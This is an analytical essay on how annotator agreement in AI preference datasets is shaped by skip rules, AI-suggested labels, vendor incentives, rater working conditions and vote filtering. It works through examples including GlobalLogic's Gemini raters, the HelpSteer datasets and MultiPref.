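The effect of a skip option on agreement depends on how the project counts skipped items. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of 80 easy items and on half of 20 hard ones. If they have to answer everything, they agree on 82%. If both skip all the hard items, their measured agreement is 90% when the project ignores skips and 92% when it counts "skip" as a label.

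*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports a case in which one of three annotators gave a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. The other two agreed more strongly on those 184 items than on the rest. A project that calculated agreement only from items that all three had labelled would get an inflated figure.

Skips are also useful data. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) combines "can't solve" answers with ordinary disagreement to estimate how ambiguous each item is. Some annotators may overuse the option, so the paper recommends attention checks and audits.

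Until December 2024, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rated answers from Google's Gemini could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes new guidelines, seen by TechCrunch, that told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge and to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

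Google gave much the same defence as it had for Bard, saying that raters also judge style and format and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. That defence is reasonable if the project keeps judgements of style and format separate from judgements of accuracy. The new rules also asked raters to add a note when they lacked expertise (Android Authority, *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output*, 2024), so Google could in principle have analysed those ratings separately.

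Neither report has data on agreement, but a simple case shows what could happen to an overall preference. Suppose two answers concern a rare heart condition, and only 20% of raters can tell that the better-presented one recommends a dangerous dose. If the other 80% skip the question, the remaining raters all agree that the dangerous answer is worse. If they have to answer and go by presentation, two raters agree 68% of the time, and a majority of three picks the dangerous answer about 90% of the time. Agreement is lower than when they skip, but a buyer who sees only the 68% might still find it reassuring.

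### Suggested labels

Some projects show annotators a label from an AI model and ask them to accept or correct it, a method called pre-annotation. Everyone sees the same suggestion, whereas annotators who decide for themselves whether to consult a chatbot may use different models or none.

A chatbot's suggestion that contradicts the majority view can lower agreement if only a small share of annotators adopt it. But if half of them accept whatever the chatbot suggests on an item where careful annotators would split 60–40, a suggestion that matches the minority view raises the chance that two annotators agree from 52% to 58% and reverses the majority. A suggestion that matches the majority view raises that chance to 68%.

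Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or already highlighted. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose.

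| | At least 3 of 5 chose it | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions shown | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| Suggestions shown, range across formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |

Annotators agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted. The excerpts and the recruitment platform stayed the same, so this is strong evidence of artificial consensus on a subjective task. Haste doesn't seem to have caused it. Annotators who saw suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, though they also had to rate the suggestions. Both groups failed checks of basic understanding at about the same rate.

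Suggestions may have helped in some cases, since annotators can easily overlook a relevant label in a list of 20. Annotators applied the label for basing decisions on data to 4 excerpts when they worked unaided and to 19 when they saw suggestions as text. Either the unaided annotators missed it in many excerpts or the others accepted a loose reading of it, and the experiment had no independent answer key to determine which.

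GPT-4 also scored higher against labels that people had made with its suggestions, because a model evaluated this way is partly compared with its own output. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unwarranted labels, was 0.79 against these labels and 0.47 against labels made without the suggestions.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a larger randomised experiment on a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI. Some had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This made them slightly less likely to reject a figure, whether it was right or wrong, and barely changed their overall accuracy. A preference task could have a similar bias if annotators had to write a justification for a tie but not for a winner.

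People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. At the 31% rate, a majority of three annotators would approve the wrong figure about 77% of the time. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect, and neither did making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect. People with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors.

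This experiment can't show how much suggestions raise agreement, because everyone in it saw suggestions and the researchers measured accuracy. But Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have all seen the same suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing the model's confidence or alternative labels, which might make annotators less likely to converge. A project could also withhold suggestions from a random share of its annotators and compare agreement in the two groups.

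## How data vendors check and manage annotators

Developers that buy preference labels rarely see annotators at work. They don't know whether someone read both answers, but they can count labels and calculate how often two people agree, so they pay based on those numbers. The vendor enforces the developer's requirements by scoring and reviewing annotators' work and dismissing those who fall short, and annotators learn which labels the reviewers accept.

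### From a developer's target to an annotator's habits

A vendor that pays its annotators $20 an hour could spend $10 on one 30-minute judgement of a pair of answers, or on two 15-minute judgements by different annotators. Only the second option produces an agreement figure to show the client, but it halves the reading time for each label.

Suppose the contract requires two annotators to agree on 80% of answer pairs. In 40% of the pairs, one answer has an obvious fault, and careful annotators agree 95% of the time. In the other 60%, the choice is a matter of taste and people split 60–40, so careful annotators agree 52% of the time. Their overall agreement is about 69%, which is below the contract's requirement.

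More careful reading won't close the gap, because these annotators are already careful. The vendor would have to raise agreement on the matters of taste to 70%, which means getting about 82% of annotators to pick the same answer instead of 60%. Stricter rules could do that, and so could replacing people who often choose the minority answer. A project manager could suppress dissent without meaning to, just by keeping whatever changes raise agreement.

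An annotator may never see the target and may notice only that her reviewer sent back the last three labels in which she preferred a short answer.

### Paying for care that nobody can see

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues treat annotation as a principal-agent problem, in which one party hires another whose effort it can't observe. The annotator chooses η, the share of pairs she judges carefully. Her utility is the value she gets from her pay, w, minus the cost of her effort:

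U(annotator) = G(w) − E(η)

The company's utility is the value of careful labels minus what it pays for them:

U(company) = μ(η) − w

Each extra dollar is worth less to the annotator than the one before, so she dislikes uncertain pay. The company can't write η into the contract, so it has to base her pay on a sample of checked labels. She chooses the level of effort that suits her best, and turns the job down if she would be better off without it.

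One common check compares her labels with a reviewer's. If careful annotators choose answer A with probability p, and the reviewer chooses it with probability pₑ, a checked label matches the reviewer's with probability

(1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, c is close to 1 and careful work is easy to tell from careless work, but c falls to zero when people are evenly split, and the check then gives no information about effort. The table applies this to a vendor that pays for each match and must compensate annotators for 3 cents' worth of effort per pair. It assumes that the vendor checks every pair and that reviewers have the same mix of tastes as annotators.

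| | People split 90–10 | People split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator matches the reviewer | 82% | 52% |
| Random clicker matches the reviewer | 50% | 50% |
| Payment per match that makes care worthwhile | 9.4 cents | $1.50 |
| Careful annotator's average pay per pair | 7.7 cents | 78 cents |
| Typical swing in pay over 100 pairs, from luck alone | 36 cents | $7.50 |

In both columns, reading carefully earns the annotator an extra $3 on average over 100 pairs, but on the contested pairs luck can easily cancel that gain. An annotator who didn't mind risk would accept the gamble. Liu and colleagues show that the company could then do as well as if it observed her effort directly, provided it could set her base pay as low as it liked. Most people want extra pay for taking a risk, and that extra is roughly what imperfect checks cost the company.

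A single bonus for reaching a pass mark also rewards effort only near the mark. Annotators far below it are unlikely to earn the bonus, and those far above it gain little by working harder. It makes sense for an annotator to aim slightly above the mark in case of bad luck, but some careful people will still miss it. Pay that rises a little with each successful check has no such threshold, which explains why the company's losses shrink faster under such a contract as it checks more labels. Dismissing anyone below a certain score works like the single bonus, except that the annotator risks losing her job.

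The formula also gives vendors a reason to turn matters of taste into rules. Suppose a vendor tells everyone, including reviewers, to prefer the more detailed answer, and 90% of them comply. A contested pair moves from the right-hand column to the left, and the necessary payment falls from $1.50 to about 9 cents. The checks become much more effective, but only at detecting compliance with the rule.

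Without such a rule, the $1.50 may reward annotators for choosing the longer answer rather than for reading carefully. If reviewers choose the longer answer 60% of the time, an annotator who always chooses it averages 90 cents per pair, 12 cents more than a careful reader earns.

Liu and colleagues prefer to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether they repeat their choices. Their main calculations of contract costs assume that a careful annotator does so 99% of the time, in which case paying about 6 cents per repeated choice would make care worthwhile. The 99% assumption may be optimistic, because the ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their "slightly better" choices only 59% of the time after three days. If those participants were being careful, the payment on similar pairs would have to be about 35 cents per repeated choice.

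The model includes a company and an annotator but no vendor. In practice, the developer has the same problem with its vendor, since it can't easily tell how hard the vendor works to find careful annotators. It can only check the labels it receives.

### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The best-documented recent case is GlobalLogic, the Hitachi subsidiary whose contractors rate and rewrite answers from Google's AI products. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, describes a workforce that grew from 25 "super raters" in May 2023 to about 1,800 raters of all kinds by January 2025, then fell to about 1,400 by May after layoffs. Super raters usually have master's or doctoral degrees.

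The Guardian published an investigation into the working conditions of people who rate Google's AI in September 2025. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarises its findings that raters earned $16 to $21 an hour and faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One rater described pressure to work faster while she was handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. The Guardian also reported that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. Wired reported five-minute timers the same month, which matches what a GlobalLogic fact-checker said in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity report.

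Raters doing this kind of work also faced short time limits earlier. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* describes people who had between 60 seconds and several minutes to compare a pair of chatbot answers. Some said they guessed because they had no time to research the answers.

The Guardian reported that raters who had given different ratings met to reconcile them. One worker said the more domineering rater prevailed.

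Meetings where two raters settle a disagreement can be useful when there is a fact to find. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of noticing a false claim, there is an 84% chance that at least one will notice it and can show the other. On a matter of taste, there is no such fact to show. Suppose people split 60–40 in favour of the longer answer, and every disagreement ends in a shared rating. Agreement rises from 52% to 100%. If the more forceful rater always prevails, and forcefulness is unrelated to taste, the longer answer still wins 60% of the time, but after each disagreement the dataset records two votes for an answer that only one rater preferred. If the rater defending the longer answer prevails in three meetings out of four, perhaps because the extra detail is easy to defend, its share rises to 72%.

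Raters might also start giving whichever rating they expect to prevail, to avoid the meeting. This incentive would resemble a matching bonus, except that raters who disagreed would face an awkward conversation instead of losing money. If GlobalLogic kept the original ratings, an analyst could recover the disagreements that the meetings removed, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the company did.

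### Pay, reviewers and dismissals

Pay may also have affected who checked raters' work at GlobalLogic. In an employee-run survey included in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalist raters averaged $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85. About 70% of respondents who had been promoted reported no raise, and the letter says that people were declining editor and reviewer roles because of the lack of money. If so, GlobalLogic may have had to choose reviewers from those willing to take on more responsibility for the same pay, who weren't necessarily its best raters.

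Wired also found a large pay gap among super raters. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reports Wired's figures as $18 to $22 an hour for those hired through subcontractors and $28 to $32 for those GlobalLogic hired directly. Raters hired through subcontractors might feel less free than direct employees to hold out in a disagreement, though nobody has tested this.

More than 200 contractors say they lost their jobs at GlobalLogic without warning in August 2025. Andrew Lauzon, who had worked there since March 2024, got the news by email. When he asked why, he was told only that the project was ramping down. Workers allege that the dismissals were part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. HR Grapevine reports that GlobalLogic declined to comment.

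An earlier dispute concerned Ricardo Levario, a super rater who circulated a union survey about pay. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) reports the union's claim that GlobalLogic banned discussion of wages on its internal forums and then fired Levario for raising the subject. In a recording the union shared, a manager encouraged staff to post memes but discouraged content that "feels negative" to others.

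None of these reports shows that GlobalLogic dismissed anyone for giving unusual ratings; the disputes are about wages and organising. But raters who could lose their jobs overnight have a reason to avoid arguing with reviewers, and if they can't talk freely, they have fewer ways to learn that others share their doubts about a guideline.

Google repeated its defence that raters' feedback doesn't directly affect its models. Its own description in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists human preference data among the materials it used to train its models after initial training. Both statements can be true if the preference data came from people other than these raters. The report gave Google a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, so outsiders can't tell whether it did. Google says that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, are responsible for working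 conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against its code of conduct.

The reports draw on a small number of interviews and are not fully independent, since Levario appears in at least three of them and Rachael Sawyer, another rater, in two. Several of the people quoted were active in the union. Their accounts are good evidence that these timers and meetings existed, but not of how many projects used them, and none of the reports compares agreement before and after a meeting.

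### What is public about agreement targets

According to Fraizer, in spring 2025 GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy and forbade them to ask one another too many questions. The article doesn't explain how GlobalLogic decided which labels were accurate.

If accuracy meant matching a reviewer, a 97% standard would be hard to meet for a moderator who relied on her own judgement. Suppose a tenth of the items are judgement calls on which a careful moderator matches the reviewer 52% of the time, and she gets everything else right. Her score is about 95%, so she fails. To reach 97%, she has to match the reviewer on 70% of the judgement calls. Reading more carefully won't be enough, so she has to learn which way the reviewer leans. Since she can't ask her colleagues much, she has to do this mostly from the guidelines and her own mistakes.

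This is an employer's target for its staff, and it may differ from what Google's contract required. No public contract between a major developer and a data vendor appears to set a target for agreement. OpenAI used its 75% cut-offs for InstructGPT to choose contractors, so they don't show what a vendor contract would require. Vendors advertise their quality controls, but the advertising shows at most what they think buyers want.

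Even a published agreement target would mean little unless the vendor explained how it calculated agreement. With two equally common labels, 80% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. A vendor that measured agreement after annotators had met to reconcile their labels could reach 100% on any material.

### How clients' categories reach annotators

Researchers had seen similar chains of authority inside data vendors before chatbots created so much of this work. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that labelled images. They found that the priorities of people above the annotators strongly shaped how annotators interpreted images, whereas previous research had largely blamed biased labels on annotators' own subjectivity. Annotators received their categories from the people above them,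 and people at the companies mostly took this for granted.

Suppose a client wants faces sorted by emotion but leaves embarrassment off the list. An annotator who sees an embarrassed face has to call it something else. If her reviewer always changes "sad" to "afraid", the whole team will soon agree on "afraid" because of the client's list and the reviewer's habit.

Miceli and Julian Posada later studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina for *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. The instructions reflected clients' views of the world, and workers who depended on the income tended to obey them. Interfaces and performance scores left workers little room to interpret the data differently.

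This fieldwork, which draws on accounts from more than one company, supports the idea that supervision can produce agreement. It is qualitative, though, so it doesn't show how much agreement would fall if annotators had more freedom. Clients also have a legitimate interest in getting the categories they paid for. For example, a company that sorts warehouse photographs by its own product codes has no use for an annotator's alternative scheme.

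### Experts who write the grading criteria

In 2025 and 2026, developers spent heavily on professionals who write down what a good answer should contain. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of The Verge and New York Magazine's *You Could Be Next*, which draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Software can test code, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers pay people in those fields to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of criteria for a particular task. Other workers grade the rubrics, use them to score chatbot answers, or write an ideal answer that meets every criterion.

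The advertised pay is far above GlobalLogic's. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes a lower offer, for copywriting from $45 an hour, which led the applicant to the vendor Mercor. Typical earnings also look more modest. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which averages about $133 each, or three hours' work at $45.

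Expertise should ease some of the pressures on annotators. A lawyer can recognise an invented precedent that a generalist would have to look up or guess at, so she has less need to judge by length or tone. She may also have hours for a task rather than minutes. And because the standards in a rubric are explicit, another lawyer can read them and object.

But a rubric can also hide disagreement, as other written rules do. Suppose a lawyer writes criteria for advice about a broken contract. One requires the answer to state the notice period correctly, which other lawyers can verify. Another requires it to recommend mediation before going to court, which 60% of lawyers would support. Two lawyers who judged that part of the advice without the rubric would agree 52% of the time. Graders who use the rubric only have to check whether the answer recommends mediation. If each gets this right 95% of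 the time, two graders agree on about 90% of answers. The lawyers' disagreement about mediation goes unmeasured if only one lawyer writes each rubric.

An annotator who writes a rubric has to satisfy its reviewer. Suppose the task pays $45 an hour for up to three and a half hours, or at most $157.50. If she uses all the paid time and then spends two unpaid hours on revisions the reviewer requested, her pay falls to about $29 an hour. Next time, she'll probably include whatever the reviewer asked for. Ten experts who share a reviewer could gradually start writing similar rubrics, and the similarity would look like professional consensus. This could also affect more data than one annotator's bias would, because graders may apply each rubric to many answers.

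These better-paid workers face time pressure too. Nearly all of those interviewed said that their projects became more demanding while the time allowed and the pay fell. Managers removed people who couldn't keep up. One worker started on a project she enjoyed and later joined an almost identical one that also required her to write prompts that would defeat an AI model. She had the same amount of time and earned $8 an hour less.

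A retail specialist with a similar assignment had her time limit reduced from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, a steeper cut than the one at GlobalLogic. She switched off the software that tracked her work and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result looked machine-written. If many experts do the same, the developer will be paying expert rates for work that shares the chatbots' habits.

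A television writer instead turned off the tracker while he read the instructions and worked unpaid whenever he went over the limit. Unrecorded work like this makes deadlines look more reasonable than they are. If he spends five hours on a task but records three and a half, a manager who sets the next deadline from the records will conclude that three and a half hours is enough. The data companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop workers from using AI. 凤凰网 doesn't report how consistent the finished rubrics were, so it is unclear how much these pressures affected them.

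The move to experts seems likely to reduce shared shortcuts where an answer contains errors that an expert can identify. Where professionals legitimately differ, it may give reviewers more influence. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that hires experts to check its annotators must also work out how to assess those experts. One way to assess experts who write rubrics would be to have two of them write criteria for the same prompt under different reviewers, then have graders score the same answers against both lists. If the rankings differed, high agreement among graders using either list would be weak evidence that the profession shared that list's standards.

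## How much agreement preference datasets contain

A dataset can show agreement only where several people judge the same answers, and much preference data has one judgement per item. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that each prompt in Anthropic's 2022 helpful and harmless data had a single annotator. Most comparisons in an older OpenAI dataset of Reddit summaries also have one label, according to Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. A reward model trained on such data learns one person's choice for each pair, and the data can't show whether a second person would have chosen the same answer.

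### Agreement in the raw votes

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported early agreement figures in 2022. OpenAI screened contractors for InstructGPT partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, and those contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Contractors who hadn't gone through that screening agreed on about 77%. Anthropic screened its crowd workers less strictly, and its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

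Measured from the 50% expected by chance in a balanced two-way choice, 73% is a kappa of 0.46, 77% is 0.54 and 63% is 0.26. (The baseline is approximate for OpenAI, whose contractors ranked several answers at once.)

An average agreement of 73% is compatible with very different levels of agreement on individual pairs. People could split 84–16 on every pair, or they might all agree on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. In the second case, more than half the labels are effectively coin flips.

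Later datasets mostly report a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two people's scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

NVIDIA used this measure for its HelpSteer datasets. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then published direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside those scores. These run from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and zero is not an option. Two people who slightly prefer opposite answers are two points apart, as are two people who choose the same answer but call it "slightly better" and "much better", so the weighted kappa penalises both disagreements equally.

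| Dataset | Measure | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Matching choices | 73% and 77% | – |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Matching choices, researchers and crowd workers | 63% | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted kappa | – | 0.89 |
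| MultiPref | Weighted kappa | 0.27 | – |

A dash here and in the tables below marks a detail missing from the published descriptions cited in this section.

The unfiltered figures show that annotators clearly respond to something in the answers but agree only modestly. The MultiPref figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also calculated a kappa of 0.39 for HelpSteer2 from the difference between each annotator's scores for the two answers. HelpSteer2 therefore has three unfiltered figures, all below 0.5.

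Two other large datasets are missing from the table. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so no two people judged the same answers. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built at Meta, has prompts with many annotators, but each person chose one answer out of four, so its raw agreement rate isn't directly comparable with rates for choices between two answers. Suppose 40% of people choose the most popular of four answers and 20% choose each of the others. Two people then agree 28% of the time. If the same people had to choose between the most popular answer and one of the others, the Bradley-Terry model would predict a 67–33 split and 56% agreement.

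### Who judged, and under what conditions

| Dataset | Annotators | Pay | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40, from Upwork and Scale AI | – | Tests that included agreement with researchers |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (2022) | 115 | – | Limited |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | About 1,000 in the US, from Scale AI | No figure published | Entry test, then removal of people who often disagreed with others |
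| MultiPref (2024) | 189 or 227, from Prolific | – | Fluent English, and a graduate degree for the expert half |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500, from Prolific | £9 an hour | English speakers, with quotas by country |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400, from Scale AI and Translated | No figure published | Degree, work experience or language fluency for specialist tasks |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 in five countries, from a labelling platform | $28 to $90 an hour | Training, attention tests and audits of written explanations |

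| Dataset | Instructions | Answer format | People per item | Individual votes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Written guidelines | Ranking of several answers | Mostly 1 | No |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | Brief, with much left to intuition | Forced choice between two | 1 | Not linked to annotators |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference | Detailed guidelines | Scores, then a six-grade forced choice | 3 to 5 | Helpfulness scores, in a later release |
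| MultiPref | – | Choice between two, with ties | 4 | Yes, in a later release |
| PRISM | None on what makes an answer good | Slider for up to four answers | 1 | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Detailed guidelines | Six-grade forced choice | 3 to 5 | – |
| Community Alignment | – | One choice from four | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues report 189 annotators for MultiPref, while Kaufmann and colleagues report 227. HelpSteer2 reused most of the annotator screening from *HelpSteer* (2023), which required annotators to complete a training course ending with a test on 35 sample responses.

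Pay is the hardest condition to compare. NVIDIA's papers describe Scale AI's pay as fair, competitive and dependent on skills and local living costs, but they give no amount. Published descriptions also rarely mention a time limit per comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants took about 70 minutes on average for the whole task, including a survey. Nobody can therefore use these datasets to check whether worse pay or shorter deadlines go with higher agreement.

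### Turning several votes into one label

MultiPref's official label for each pair is the majority choice, so a 3–1 split looks the same as a unanimous vote. Larger panels also produce more repeatable majority labels, even if individuals agree no more than before. If people split 60–40 on a pair, two panels of three would reach the same majority verdict 54% of the time, and two panels of 25 would do so 74% of the time. Someone who reran the project with large panels and got mostly the same labels could easily mistake that repeatability for consensus among annotators.

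HelpSteer2-Preference is the clearest documented case of excluding outlying votes. For each pair of answers, the researchers kept the three votes closest to one another and averaged them. If five people vote −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three votes are 1, 2 and 2, so a 3–2 split becomes unanimous agreement that the second answer is better.

The researchers then removed contested pairs in two steps. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three closest votes were still more than two points apart. They also excluded from training the 22% of remaining pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, such as those with votes of −1, −1 and 1. This left about 70% of the original pairs.

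In every pair that remains after filtering, all the retained votes favor the same answer. Retained votes that favor different answers are either more than two points apart or all "slightly better", in which case their average rounds to zero, and the pair is removed either way. The filtering therefore guarantees 100% agreement about which answer is better, and the final kappa of 0.88 measures only how closely annotators matched on the strength of their preference.

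To see how much the filters can do on their own, imagine three people who click at random on the six grades.

| Stage | Random clicks: pairs left | Random clicks: kappa | Real votes: pairs left | Real votes: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.49 |
| After removing pairs with widely spread votes | 28% | 0.83 | 90% | 0.84 |
| After removing averages near zero | 25% | 0.86 | 70% | 0.88 |

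The filtered kappas are nearly the same for random clicks and real votes. NVIDIA's annotators were clearly not clicking at random, but the evidence for that comes from the unfiltered kappa of 0.49 and the larger share of pairs that survived filtering. The survival rate slightly overstates their agreement, because some pairs had more than three votes. Among five votes, at least three must favour the same answer, and three votes for the same answer are never more than two points apart. A pair with five valid votes therefore always passes the spread test, however much the annotators disagree.

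In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used almost the same procedure for more than 40,000 pairs and reported a kappa of 0.89 for the filtered data. They credit recruitment, quality control and the filtering itself, which is fair. But because the data were selected this way, the kappa can't be read as strong agreement between annotators, as a value above 0.8 usually is.

HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores went through similar steps. The vendor clarified the guidelines, reviewed each annotation at least twice and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and the project kept only the three closest scores. After these steps, kappa had risen from 0.47 to 0.71. It reached 0.79 when the researchers dropped another 10% of the samples, those whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. In total, they and the vendor excluded about half of all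 annotations. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement may have come from individual preferences rather than misunderstanding the task.

NVIDIA had a practical reason to filter, because contradictory labels probably make reward models harder to train. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rate the better of two answers higher. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's data and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. But HelpSteer2 also used different prompts, and its answers came from stronger models, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the filtering. Each RewardBench item also has a single correct choice, so a model loses no points for being too decisive about matters of taste.

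Users will keep asking questions like the one about the necklaces even after contested pairs are removed from the training data. The reward model will then score the answers using whatever it learned from pairs on which people agreed.

Halpern and colleagues propose preserving disagreement by training several reward models, so that the share preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it. If 60% of annotators choose the short answer, about 60% of the models should too. They prove that some set of k reward models can match people's preferences with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k), so 25 models are enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. In practice, the models have to learn from a handful of votes per pair, and four votes give only a rough estimate of a population's preferences. The method also reproduces votes regardless of why people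 cast them, so if half the annotators chose the longer answer to save time, about half the models will prefer it.

### Pairs that divide annotators

*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the votes that this kind of processing hides. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

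The share of divided pairs depends on how many people vote on each pair. If each voter has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular response, two voters will agree 73% of the time, as in OpenAI's data. At that rate, 40% of pairs will have at least one dissenter among three voters, 50% among four and 58% among five. MultiPref's 39% is therefore compatible with agreement similar to OpenAI's.

Zhang and colleagues read pairs of responses that had divided annotators and found that length was the most common factor. Formatting played a part in 20% of the pairs from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. For creative requests, such as a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", annotators often just had different tastes.

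MultiPref and HelpSteer2 differed more on refusals. In 20% of the divided MultiPref pairs, both answers declined the request or challenged its premise, and annotators disagreed about which did so better. Another 16% involved a refusal on safety grounds. HelpSteer2 had no divided pairs of either kind, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2's annotators were instructed to flag unsafe content.

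Standard reward models' scores were little help in identifying which pairs people had disagreed on. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the scores a model gave the two responses in a pair could identify disagreement, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models trained on aggregated labels achieved 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on every vote achieved 0.44 and 0.49, respectively.

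Zhang and colleagues replace the single reward score for each answer with a mean and a spread. The difference between two answers' rewards then has a spread too, and the model uses it to predict how annotators will vote. A difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 points counts as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties, with 23% of people significantly preferring each answer. Single scores would show a gap of zero in both cases, so they can't distinguish a pair that nobody feels strongly about from one that people feel strongly about in opposite directions.

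This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at identifying pairs of answers that divided annotators, and it predicted individual choices about as accurately as the standard models. A related version scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The gains are real but small, and they show that the text of two answers only weakly indicates whether people will disagree about them.

Zhang and colleagues also asked a language model to judge pairs of answers from MultiPref. It declared a winner about as often when annotators were divided (74% of pairs) as when agreement was high (73%). When annotators were split between an answer that refused a request and one that complied, the model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer that replaces some of its annotators with such a judge would get consistent verdicts on questions that divide people.

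### Rival explanations for the agreement that remains

Working conditions are only one possible explanation for the modest agreement in the raw votes. Annotators may also agree because some answers are better. In HelpSteer2, scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that annotators mainly rewarded answers they believed to be accurate. But the same people gave both scores, so someone who liked an answer may also have assumed it was correct.

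PRISM offers some independent support. Before seeing any answers, its participants rated the importance of various qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little variation. The importance of a model reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and ratings varied widely. People seem to agree more about wanting accurate, useful answers than about what else a chatbot should do, although almost anyone asked directly would agree that facts matter.

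Easy items can also raise agreement, since most people will notice if one model is much weaker than another. Projects also exclude some of the prompts most likely to divide people. HelpSteer3-Preference filtered out potentially unsafe content before annotation, and its guidelines told annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and anything unsafe, even in fiction. These precautions are sensible for a company that wants to publish its data, but they mean that a high kappa does not measure whether people agree on how a chatbot should handle such requests.

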